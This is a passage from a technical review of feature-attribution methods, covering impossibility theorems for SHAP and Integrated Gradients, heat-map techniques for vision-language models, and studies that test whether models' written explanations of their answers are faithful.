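The score compares the function's output at the input with its output at the baseline, and does not depend on the function's slope at the input. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) lack these properties, so the theorems do not apply to them.

### Three models with one feature

As an example, three models made of straight lines have a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Each continues in the same direction just beyond 1.

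| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Direction at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Rising |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falling |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Rising |

A and B get the same attribution, although a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. C gets an attribution of zero, but its output still responds to the feature. A and C are the same function from 0.5 upwards. Their attributions differ only because the models differ below 0.5, which is irrelevant to the effect of small changes at 1.

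Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score while the model and the input stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$ and an input where $x_2 = 4$. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $-16 + 13 = -3$. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is $+12$. In both cases the slope at the input is $-8$, so raising $x_2$ from 4 lowers the output.

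Interactions between features can also produce a misleading zero. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a Shapley value averages effects that can be positive and negative, and so cancel out.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

To find out how general the problem is, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. For the hospital tag, the null hypothesis could be that the output stays the same when the tag's pixels change a little, and the alternative that it changes by at least a certain amount. The user sees only the attribution and applies some decision rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Then

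$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst-case figures because the infimum (inf) takes the lowest value over all models in the group. A user who guesses at random, ignoring the attribution and rejecting with probability $\tau$, achieves a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$.

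The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary in an interval around the input, and part of the baseline lies in that interval but outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. With a black baseline, this excludes pixels that are nearly black themselves. (The exception is no help with Integrated Gradients, which scores fully black pixels zero anyway.)
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that show either behaviour near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy this at a modest size.

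Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every decision rule satisfy

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

Suppose a rule has at least a 90% chance of detecting any model that uses the tag. It then also has at least a 90% chance of raising a false alarm about some model that ignores the tag.

This theorem concerns the consequences of completeness and linearity, two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. Some later papers misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) similarly presents it as a conflict between desirable properties.

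### Why the theorem holds

The proof leaves a model unchanged near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. In the one-feature example, suppose the user asks about the neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1, where the model is $f(x) = x$. The attribution is $f(1) - f(0) = 1 - f(0)$, so it equals a chosen number $\phi$ when $f(0) = 1 - \phi$. A straight line with slope $(\phi - 0.1)/0.9$ connects this value to $f(0.9) = 0.9$ at the edge of the neighbourhood. The slope is about $-0.11$ for an attribution of 0 and 11 for an attribution of 10.

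The same construction works for a model that falls near the input, such as $f(x) = 2 - x$. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, whatever its value. If the baseline is a distribution, tilting the line changes the average output, and we can again solve for the slope. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Take a model $f_0$ from $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model $f_1$ from $\mathcal{F}_1$ that have the same attribution $\phi$. The decision rule must return the same probability $h(\phi)$ for both. Specificity is then at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and sensitivity at most $h(\phi)$, so they add up to at most 1.

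Any summary of a complicated model leaves something out, so some different models share an attribution. These models can differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for groups of features too, which matters because a tag or a patch of an image is a group of features.

Model B has a single bend, and any network used in practice can produce one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, therefore overstates the non-linearity involved when it calls the theorem unsurprising because it concerns highly non-linear models.

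### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues first study its frequency in a family of simple curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that under certain baselines the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of these curves. For example, let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be $-0.8$ or $0.8$ with equal probability. The attribution is then $0.36a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

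Trained networks might still have some structure that makes attributions more reliable. To test this, the researchers used eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and the age of abalone. The other three were collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds, took 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The resulting outputs gave them the true answers to two questions:

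- Recourse: is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it did in 80% of comparable tests on other examples?

The researchers then tried to answer both questions from attributions alone, using the signed score for recourse and its size for spurious features, at 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on small tables are simple enough for a gradient to remain accurate some distance from the input.

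The image result is limited evidence against heat maps. The researchers tested ten features per image, each a single pixel. A single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier, so there was little for any method to detect. SHAP also scored blocks of pixels rather than individual ones. Doctors look at highlighted regions, and the experiment did not test whether those are more reliable than single pixels.

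None of the networks was a vision-language model. Vision-language models contain smooth operations, so they can only approximate the theorem's piecewise linear functions. But with billions of parameters they can do so very closely, and their size is no reason to expect better attributions.

If a model is nearly linear, the problem largely disappears. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. They show that, for a smooth model, the scores from every such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder, which is zero if there is no curvature. They consider the usual properties too restrictive and keep only linearity. One version of their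 alternative scores a feature by the model's average output with that feature held fixed. This score is also a level of output, so it does not show whether the output is rising or falling.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

A gradient has no baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the input cannot distort it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient correctly separates models that respond to a feature from models that hardly do. Methods that are both complete and linear can still fail at this task, however small the changes are.

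The distance that counts as small enough depends on the model. As printed, their proposition gives a single distance for a whole class of models, but the proof gives a separate distance for each model, and only this weaker claim holds. No single distance works because a flat function and a function with a narrow bump right next to the input both have a gradient of zero at the input, and some bump is narrow enough to fit within any distance fixed in advance.

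*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general theory for tabular data. It represents the user's background knowledge as a class of functions the model might be. Seeing the prediction at one input rules out some of these functions, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative if the functions left after seeing both can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample of other inputs than the functions left after seeing only the prediction.

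| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | The slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Any one input with a different label | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth |
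| The closest input with a different label | None of these classes | The model belongs to any of these classes |

Knowing the closest input with a different label is useful because every nearer input must have the original label. In practice, search algorithms find a fairly close input, but it may not be the closest.

Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap. A thousand gradients are therefore no more conclusive than one, unless the user also knows something about the model's complexity.

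However, Günther and colleagues require certainty. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't meet that standard because every pattern of outputs on a finite sample remains possible. If we draw a new case at random from those the anchor covers, we can still expect the same output 95% of the time, which is enough for many purposes. They leave a probabilistic version to future work and still regard explanations as useful for debugging and exploring data.

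Averaging many explanations can miss a feature's influence even when each one is computed exactly. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function on a ring-shaped cloud of data. The output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP combines features from different cases and so runs the model on points off the ring, where the researchers chose outputs that cancel the first feature's effect.

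To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the scores. A small average score then guarantees that the feature has little influence on the model's output for the shuffled data. Shuffling every pixel of X-rays this way would produce noise, so the guarantee would mostly apply to images unlike real X-rays.

### Asking the model directly

Some newer attribution methods avoid the theorem by giving up the two properties it requires. *Prospector Heads* (2024) did so deliberately. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning. But avoiding the theorem does not make a method reliable. The theorem doesn't cover gradients or LIME either, and they did no better than guessing on images.

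Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to state the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the question is whether the output ever rises by at least $\varepsilon$ when $p$ features each increase by up to $\delta$. The user draws $n$ random combinations of changes, runs the model on each, and concludes that it is sensitive if any run raises the output. This never produces a false alarm about a model whose output cannot rise in that range. If the output never changes faster than a rate $L$, they calculate a sensitivity of

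$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\right)^n$$

In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels, $L$ is 1, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output from changes of up to 5% in the pixels. Each random run has a chance of $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500, of hitting the right region. Reaching a sensitivity of 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With the same settings, one pixel needs five runs and 20 pixels need about 210 million. A single 14-by-14 patch, the size MedGemma's image encoder uses, has 196 pixels and would need about $2 \times 10^{78}$ runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number grows exponentially however the runs are chosen.

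Even these figures are too low for some models, because the formula assumes that the output peaks well inside the tested range. If it peaks in a corner, with all ten pixels at their maximum, the chance per run falls to $0.2^{10}$ and the watermark example needs about 22 million runs.

Testing every possible combination of changes to an image would take an enormous number of runs, but most practical questions are narrower. A hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on a tag can black out the tag in an X-ray and run the model once more. Doing this for 1,000 X-rays takes 1,000 extra runs and shows how often the answer changes, which no collection of attributions is guaranteed to show. The test covers only that edit, and someone has to suspect the tag before running it.

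Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tried to add similar checks to existing attribution methods. Their procedure changes each feature slightly without changing the prediction, recomputes the scores, and lowers those that fluctuate. On synthetic data, this improved their combined measure of faithfulness and dependence on the output by only 1.8% on average, so the procedure is a poor substitute for testing the change of interest.

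Direct tests also need a comparison, because any edit may shift a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) checks whether changing a targeted detail, such as a patient's gender, shifts a language model's output more than harmless changes do. Comparing the model's probabilities before and after each edit detected moderate effects, while counting how often the answer flipped mostly missed them. For the hospital tag, a suitable comparison would be to black out the tag and, separately, an equally large patch of empty background, and record how far each edit moves the probability of "yes".

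## Heat maps for models that answer in words

When the whole answer is one word, it is simple to check whether an edit changes the probability of "yes." A vision-language model may instead reply, "The heart takes up more than half the width of the chest, so yes, it is enlarged." Anyone computing a heat map for this reply must first choose which words to explain.

### Which words to explain

Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the tokens of the reply, $v$ the image and $q$ the question. For any set $A$ of positions in the reply, a heat map can explain

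$$f_A = \sum_{t\in A} \log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The set can contain a single word such as "enlarged", only the "yes", or every word. The choice matters because, by the time the model reaches "yes", it has already written that the heart takes up more than half of the chest. Hiding the heart may then hardly lower the probability of "yes", even though the heart led the model to write the earlier words.

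Explaining the whole reply avoids this problem, since $f_A$ is then the log-probability of the entire text given the image and the question, summed over its words. But many of those words follow from grammar, and the sum includes them alongside "enlarged". Another option is to change the image and let the model write a new reply. That captures every way the image affects the answer, but it brings back the problem of deciding when two differently worded replies count as the same.

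### Maps for one word at a time

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA-CAM as adapting a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM to the probability of a generated token. Like Grad-CAM, it needs gradients, and its maps are sensitive to the choice of layer. Chen and colleagues tested it on the names of objects in image captions written by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The hottest point of the map fell inside a box around the named object only 22% of the time.

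AttnLRP is based on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backward through the network. If a unit's share of the score is 8 and it received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, a principle called conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, applied such rules only inside the attention blocks.

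Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024. In the efficient form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes, it takes one backward pass, like an ordinary gradient, but follows modified rules at the attention layers, the normalisation layers and other non-linear steps. With $\widetilde{\nabla}_x z$ for this modified gradient of the output $z$, the scores are

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

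where $\odot$ multiplies each input value by its own derivative. Conservation ensures that the scores add up but, like completeness, does not make them correct.

Neither method removes what earlier words leave behind. In the caption "a cat on a banana tree", the map for "banana" may also light up the cat, because the model has just written about it. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes a correction for this, known as TAM. The software computes a map $A_i$ of how strongly each image position activates word $i$, estimates from the maps of all earlier words how much of it is interference, and subtracts that estimate:

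$$\bar{A}_i = \mathcal{D}\big(A_i - s\,\mathcal{E}(A_1,\dots,A_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the estimate, $s$ scales it, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a filter that removes speckles. TAM is fast because it needs the model's internal activations but no gradients. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it took about 5 seconds per word on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and its hottest point fell inside the correct box 54% of the time, compared with only 18% on LLaVA-1.5, an older model. TAM explains one token at a time, so it cannot show what supported a phrase or a sentence.

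Reading attention weights is even simpler. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines the attention from each answer word to the image, across all heads and layers, in models that read charts.

### One map for a whole reply

GLIMPSE, the method that Shen proposes, combines the maps of all the words in a reply. It works in three steps:

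1. In each layer, multiply every attention weight by its gradient and keep the positive products.
2. Add up the layers, giving more weight to deeper layers and to layers with large gradients. This produces a map $R_t$ for each word $t$.
3. Average the word maps, using the weights $\beta_t$ below.

$$R = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

The weight depends on the probability the model gave the word ($p_t$) and on how strongly the word draws on the question ($a_t$). The method needs one backward pass for every generated token.

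Weighting by probability makes the combined map cleaner, but it can also hide problems. In one of Shen's examples, a model listing the food on a table invents noodles, and the word gets a low weight because the model gave it a low probability. If a model invented a fracture in a radiology report and gave the word "fracture" a low probability, the combined map would hardly show where the word came from. The user would have to look at the separate map for that word.

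Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, comparing its maps with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.250, against 0.171 for the best of the other methods. An earlier study used IGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask over the image, and found a correlation of −0.20. Its researchers concluded that vision-language models look at different regions from people. Shen argues that the method was at fault, though the two studies used different models and perhaps different questions. Results also depend heavily on settings. Without the extra weight on deeper layers, GLIMPSE's correlation fell to −0.167, and Shen reports results for the settings that scored best. A map of where a model "looks" may therefore partly reflect the software used to make it.

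Agreement with people is evidence that a map is plausible, so Shen also tested whether the maps were faithful to the model, by removing the regions that a map ranks highest (deletion) and by restoring them to a blurred image (insertion). If a map is good, the probability of the reply falls quickly under deletion and recovers quickly under insertion. Over the first 30% of the image, GLIMPSE scored 0.617 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.424 on insertion (higher is better). It beat the other methods, but maps of human attention did better on both tests, scoring 0.589 and 0.502. So GLIMPSE still misses regions the model depends on, and people who knew nothing about the model's internals identified those regions more accurately.

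### Tracing evidence through earlier words

Explaining only the word "yes" can miss some of the image's influence, because the image may have affected that word through the sentence the model wrote before it. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to recover this indirect influence with a method called VTRACE. In one of their examples, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap, and the model wrote words such as "wearing" and "badge" before answering. A score for direct influence alone ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the earlier words raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

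The method first computes a link strength $W_{ij}$ from every token $i$ to every later token $j$. A link is strong if $j$ pays attention to $i$ and the information from $i$ points in the same direction as the change this produces at $j$. The software then adds up paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight longer paths get. The sum has finitely many terms because tokens can only influence later ones. For example, suppose the cap has a link of 0.1 to the answer and 0.5 to each of "wearing" and "badge", and each of those words has a link of 0.4 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$ and no other links, the cap's total influence is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, five times its direct influence.

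Yuan and colleagues also found that text tends to crowd out the image when a method ranks both together. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two existing methods put no image patch among their ten most important tokens, while option letters and punctuation ranked highly. VTRACE corrects for this by hiding the image, the text and then both, and recording how far the log-probability of the reply drops each time. With $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ for the three drops, the image's Shapley value is

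$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the text's value is the same with $I$ and $T$ swapped. If the drops are 2, 3 and 4, the image gets 1.5 and the text 2.5, so the image's share is 37.5%. The software rescales the image scores to match that share.

Leaving out the indirect paths lowered the insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470, so those paths carry information about what supports a reply. The link strengths are still readings of internal signals, so a strong path from the cap to the answer needs to be checked by covering the cap and running the model again.

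### Searching for the regions that support an answer

EAGLE, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, runs the model on altered images from the start. It divides the picture into superpixels, 64 in their best setting, and looks for a set $S$ of regions that does two things. Showing only $S$ should make the chosen words likely, and removing $S$ from the full image $V$ should make them unlikely. For chosen words at positions $t \in A$, the search maximises

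$$F(S) = \sum_{t\in A} p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_{t\in A}\big(1 - p(y_t \mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

with the question and the earlier words held fixed. Testing every possible set is out of the question, so the search is greedy. It tries each region alone, keeps the best, tries adding each of the remaining 63, and continues until it has ranked them all. That requires $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ evaluations.

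Because EAGLE needs no gradients, it uses much less memory than gradient methods. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it needed 17.68 GB, compared with 96.90 GB for IGOS++. The gap was smaller for answers to questions, which are usually shorter than captions: 17.40 GB compared with 32.76 GB. But EAGLE is slower, taking 436 seconds per caption compared with 63 seconds for IGOS++. It is therefore practical for investigating a few worrying cases on modest hardware, but slow for checking every X-ray in a busy department.

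EAGLE had the best insertion and deletion scores of all the methods tested. This is partly by design, because the two halves of $F$ are almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the hottest point on its map fell inside the named object's box 78% of the time. That result is more independent of $F$, but it measures only whether the map finds the object, not whether the model used it.

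Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to investigate mistakes. When InternVL3.5, another open model, failed to recognise a spoon partly hidden by a fork, EAGLE identified the head of the fork as the region that worked against the correct answer. After they removed that region, the model recognised the spoon.

### How much of the answer comes from the text

EAGLE's advantage over other methods was much smaller on questions than on captions. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it improved the insertion score by 25.0% on captions and 4.3% on questions. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 12.7% and 2.6%. Chen and colleagues say this is because answers to questions rely more on reasoning and language priors (expectations about which words usually go together).

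The deletion scores support that explanation. As the software removed regions of the image from most to least important, the average probability was 0.46 for the words in Qwen's captions and 0.70 for the words in its answers. If an answer stays likely without most of the image, the image has little influence for even a perfect map to show. Counting only words that depended strongly on the image raised the gain on questions to 18.6%, but it also raised the gain on captions, to 41.9%.

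Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) measured the split between image and text directly in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*. They computed a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word of the input and every patch of the image, averaged over the words of the output, and defined the text's share as

$$\text{T} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

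The researchers tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 billion parameters, on 100 random samples per dataset. On the question-answering dataset VQA, the text's share was 85%, 87%, 89% and 97% for the four models. Newer models may rely on text and images in different proportions.

A text share of 87% does not mean that the model could answer 87% of the questions without the image. Changing "Is the heart enlarged?" to "Is the heart normal?" should reverse the answer, so the words of the question would have large Shapley values even in a model that reads X-rays perfectly. Nobody knows what text share such a model would have, so the measure is more useful for comparing models, or two outputs of the same model.

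The text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the four models explained their answers than when they gave them. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why models rely more on the image when explaining answers they produced largely without it. Part of the drop may occur because an explanation describes more of the picture than a one-word answer does. Even so, the evidence behind an explanation can differ from the evidence behind the answer.

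### Asking about strips of the image

*AnswerMap* (2026), published in September, builds a heat map from the model's answers to simple questions. The software cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows each strip to the model alone, asking whether it contains the thing the user is interested in. From the scores $z$ for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, it computes a probability for each strip:

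$$p = \frac{e^{z_\text{yes}}}{e^{z_\text{yes}} + e^{z_\text{no}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{column}}$$

Each cell's score is the product of its row's probability and its column's probability. If the row has a probability of 0.9 and the column 0.8, the cell scores 0.72. A map of 64 cells needs 16 runs, while occlusion needs 65 on the same grid. On Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the map took 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.80 seconds for occlusion.

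The researchers removed the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the image, and measured how often correct answers changed. On questions about text in photographs, removing the cells AnswerMap scored highest changed 53.4% of correct answers, compared with 48.8% for occlusion, 18.8% for the best attention map and 8.2% for randomly chosen cells. On a 30-billion-parameter model, AnswerMap and occlusion were practically tied, at 45.8% and 45.0%, so AnswerMap's main advantage is that it needs less computation.

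In a second test, the researchers asked the model to point to an object and checked whether each map ranked that spot above a random cell. AnswerMap did so 82% of the time, or 85% with a combination of coarser grids. Attention maps did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, because much of the attention goes to a few image positions unrelated to the question. AnswerMap's agreement with the model's pointing shows that it captures where the model recognises an object. This is weaker evidence about why the model gave a particular answer, since the strips and the pointing request both concern location.

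The height of the map's peak did not predict whether the model needed the image to answer. Also, because the map only combines rows with columns, when two matching objects are in different rows and columns, it also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

A more basic problem is that diagnosing an enlarged heart requires comparing the heart's width with the chest's, and a vertical strip covering an eighth of the X-ray doesn't show the full width of either. The model might recognise heart tissue in several strips but be unable to tell from any one of them whether the heart is enlarged. The method suits findings in a specific location, such as a nodule or a pacemaker, much better than findings that depend on a comparison across the image.

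### What outsiders can run

The methods differ widely in what they need from the model. The compute figures below come from tests on different models and hardware, so they are only a rough guide. Figures with no model named are for captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Method | What it explains | Access needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | Chosen words | Gradients and activations | 47 GB, 22 seconds |
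| IGOS++ | Chosen words | Gradients | 97 GB, 63 seconds |
| AttnLRP | Chosen words | Full network, with modified gradients | 87 GB for about 3,000 tokens (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| TAM | One token | Activations | 19 GB, 5 seconds |
| GLIMPSE | Each word and the whole reply | Attention weights and gradients | One backward pass per generated token |
| VTRACE | Chosen words or the whole reply | Attention weights and activations | 31 GB for about 3,000 tokens (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
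| EAGLE | Chosen words | Probability of each chosen word | 18 GB, 436 seconds |
| AnswerMap | Where the model recognises something | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" as first word | 16 short runs, 0.4 seconds (Qwen3-VL-4B) |

The companies behind closed frontier models do not give outsiders, such as hospitals, regulators and independent researchers, access to the models' weights, gradients or attention. Only the companies themselves can therefore run the first six methods in the table on these models. Chen and colleagues describe EAGLE as a black-box method, but it needs the probability of each word of a fixed reply as the image changes, so the interface must score text that the user supplies as well as generate replies.

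*AnswerMap* includes maps for GPT-6-sol, a closed model, made through its ordinary interface. In one example, a basic map that took 16 calls highlighted two trucks, and a finer map that took 58 calls narrowed this to the truck in the query. These examples have no measured scores, but they show that the method can work on some closed models. Not every interface returns the scores the method needs, so what outsiders can do depends on what each company chooses to reveal.

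Even with full access, a heat map needs checking, because someone can alter the map without changing the prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* showed this in 2026 for models that match images with text.

If an interface returns only text, a user can still edit an image, ask again and compare the replies. Many users will instead ask the model to explain its answer, which is easier.

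### Testing what models write about their own answers

Two studies from September 2026 tested such written explanations by changing the input and comparing what the model had written with what it then did. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld part of the input. They tested ten models, including the proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks:

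- naming a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster;
- deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, from a formula or a graph;
- finding the maximum flow through a network, from a description or a drawing;
- answering questions about a driving scene from six cameras, which the researchers split into two groups of three.

Each model first received only one of the two inputs. It gave an answer, predicted the answer it would give with both, and indicated whether the one input was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the first. The table gives the median across models and across both choices of missing input.

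| Task | Predicted to change | Did change | Changed answers for which the model had called its input insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Functions | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Network flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

The models' answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two. For the tasks on functions and networks, predicting no change is reasonable because the picture and the text contain the same information. The models' predictions were wrong on these tasks because the models did not read both forms equally well.

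The film result is partly due to a strict scoring rule, which counted adding or dropping one genre as a change. Under a looser rule that accepted largely overlapping sets of genres, the median was still 62.9%. The wording of the prompt mattered more. The prompt included a hint that repeating the answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing, and removing that hint for two of the models raised their median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, the models still underestimated the change in 52 of 64 cases.

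Models showed a similar bias when asked to explain answers they had given with both the image and the text. On films, their explanations implied that the text alone would have been enough in 48.8% of cases, but in tests it was enough in 25.5%. The explanations implied that neither input alone would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, compared with 38.0% in the tests.

For each driving question, annotators marked which camera showed the evidence. When a model's explanation pointed to a single group of cameras, it was the right group 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the group was inferred from which input reproduced the answer. This part of the study had only 55 questions, and naming where the evidence is does not prove that the model used it. Still, the result suggests that a written explanation can be a good guide to where a person should look, even when it poorly predicts what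 the model would do with other evidence.

The other study, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), edited the particular evidence that a model cited. In one case, a model identified a racket and gave its strings as the reason. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface and asked again, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

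Their procedure automates this. A language model picks up to two visual details from the explanation, an image editor changes them, and software checks that the change is mostly in the right place. A language model then judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image. The answer does not always have to change. If the editor removes a car's headlights, for example, the model may still answer "car" as long as it no longer mentions headlights. A response scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation fit, and 0 otherwise.

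Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the six models, averaging 0.60 across 300 image-question pairs. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Answers usually fitted the edited image more often than explanations did. After the first edit, for example, 71% of Gemini's answers and 61% of its explanations fitted. Questions about the position and orientation of objects were hardest, and Gemini scored 0.43 on them.

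The exact scores depend on the setup. Using a different language model to extract the details and judge the responses lowered Gemini's score from 0.60 to 0.54. Two people who checked 100 of the edits agreed on 88, and the automatic judge matched them on 83 of those. The check on the edits was fairly loose, allowing changes to just under 30% of the pixels outside the target, but the human reviewers mostly agreed with its decisions. The researchers chose questions sensitive to visual changes, so these scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions.

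A model can fail this test because it never used the strings to identify the racket, which would make its explanation unfaithful, or because it used them the first time but then failed to notice the edit, which would be an error of perception. Both give a doctor reason for caution, but they need different fixes. Ding and colleagues are also careful about successes, which they take to mean only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency.

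## How explanations are tested for faithfulness

A researcher can test a written explanation that cites a racket's strings by editing the strings in the image and asking the model again. A heat map is harder to test because it consists of scores, and nobody knows the correct scores for a large network. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which checks one property that a faithful map should have. A map can pass one of these tests without being faithful, and methods that do well on one test often do badly on another.

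### Randomising the model

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change once that learning is gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea in two tests of image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

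Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper variant of Grad-CAM that had helped online workers pick the better of two classifiers, also failed. Maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores almost immediately became unrelated to the original signs, a change that a viewer looking only at brightness would miss.

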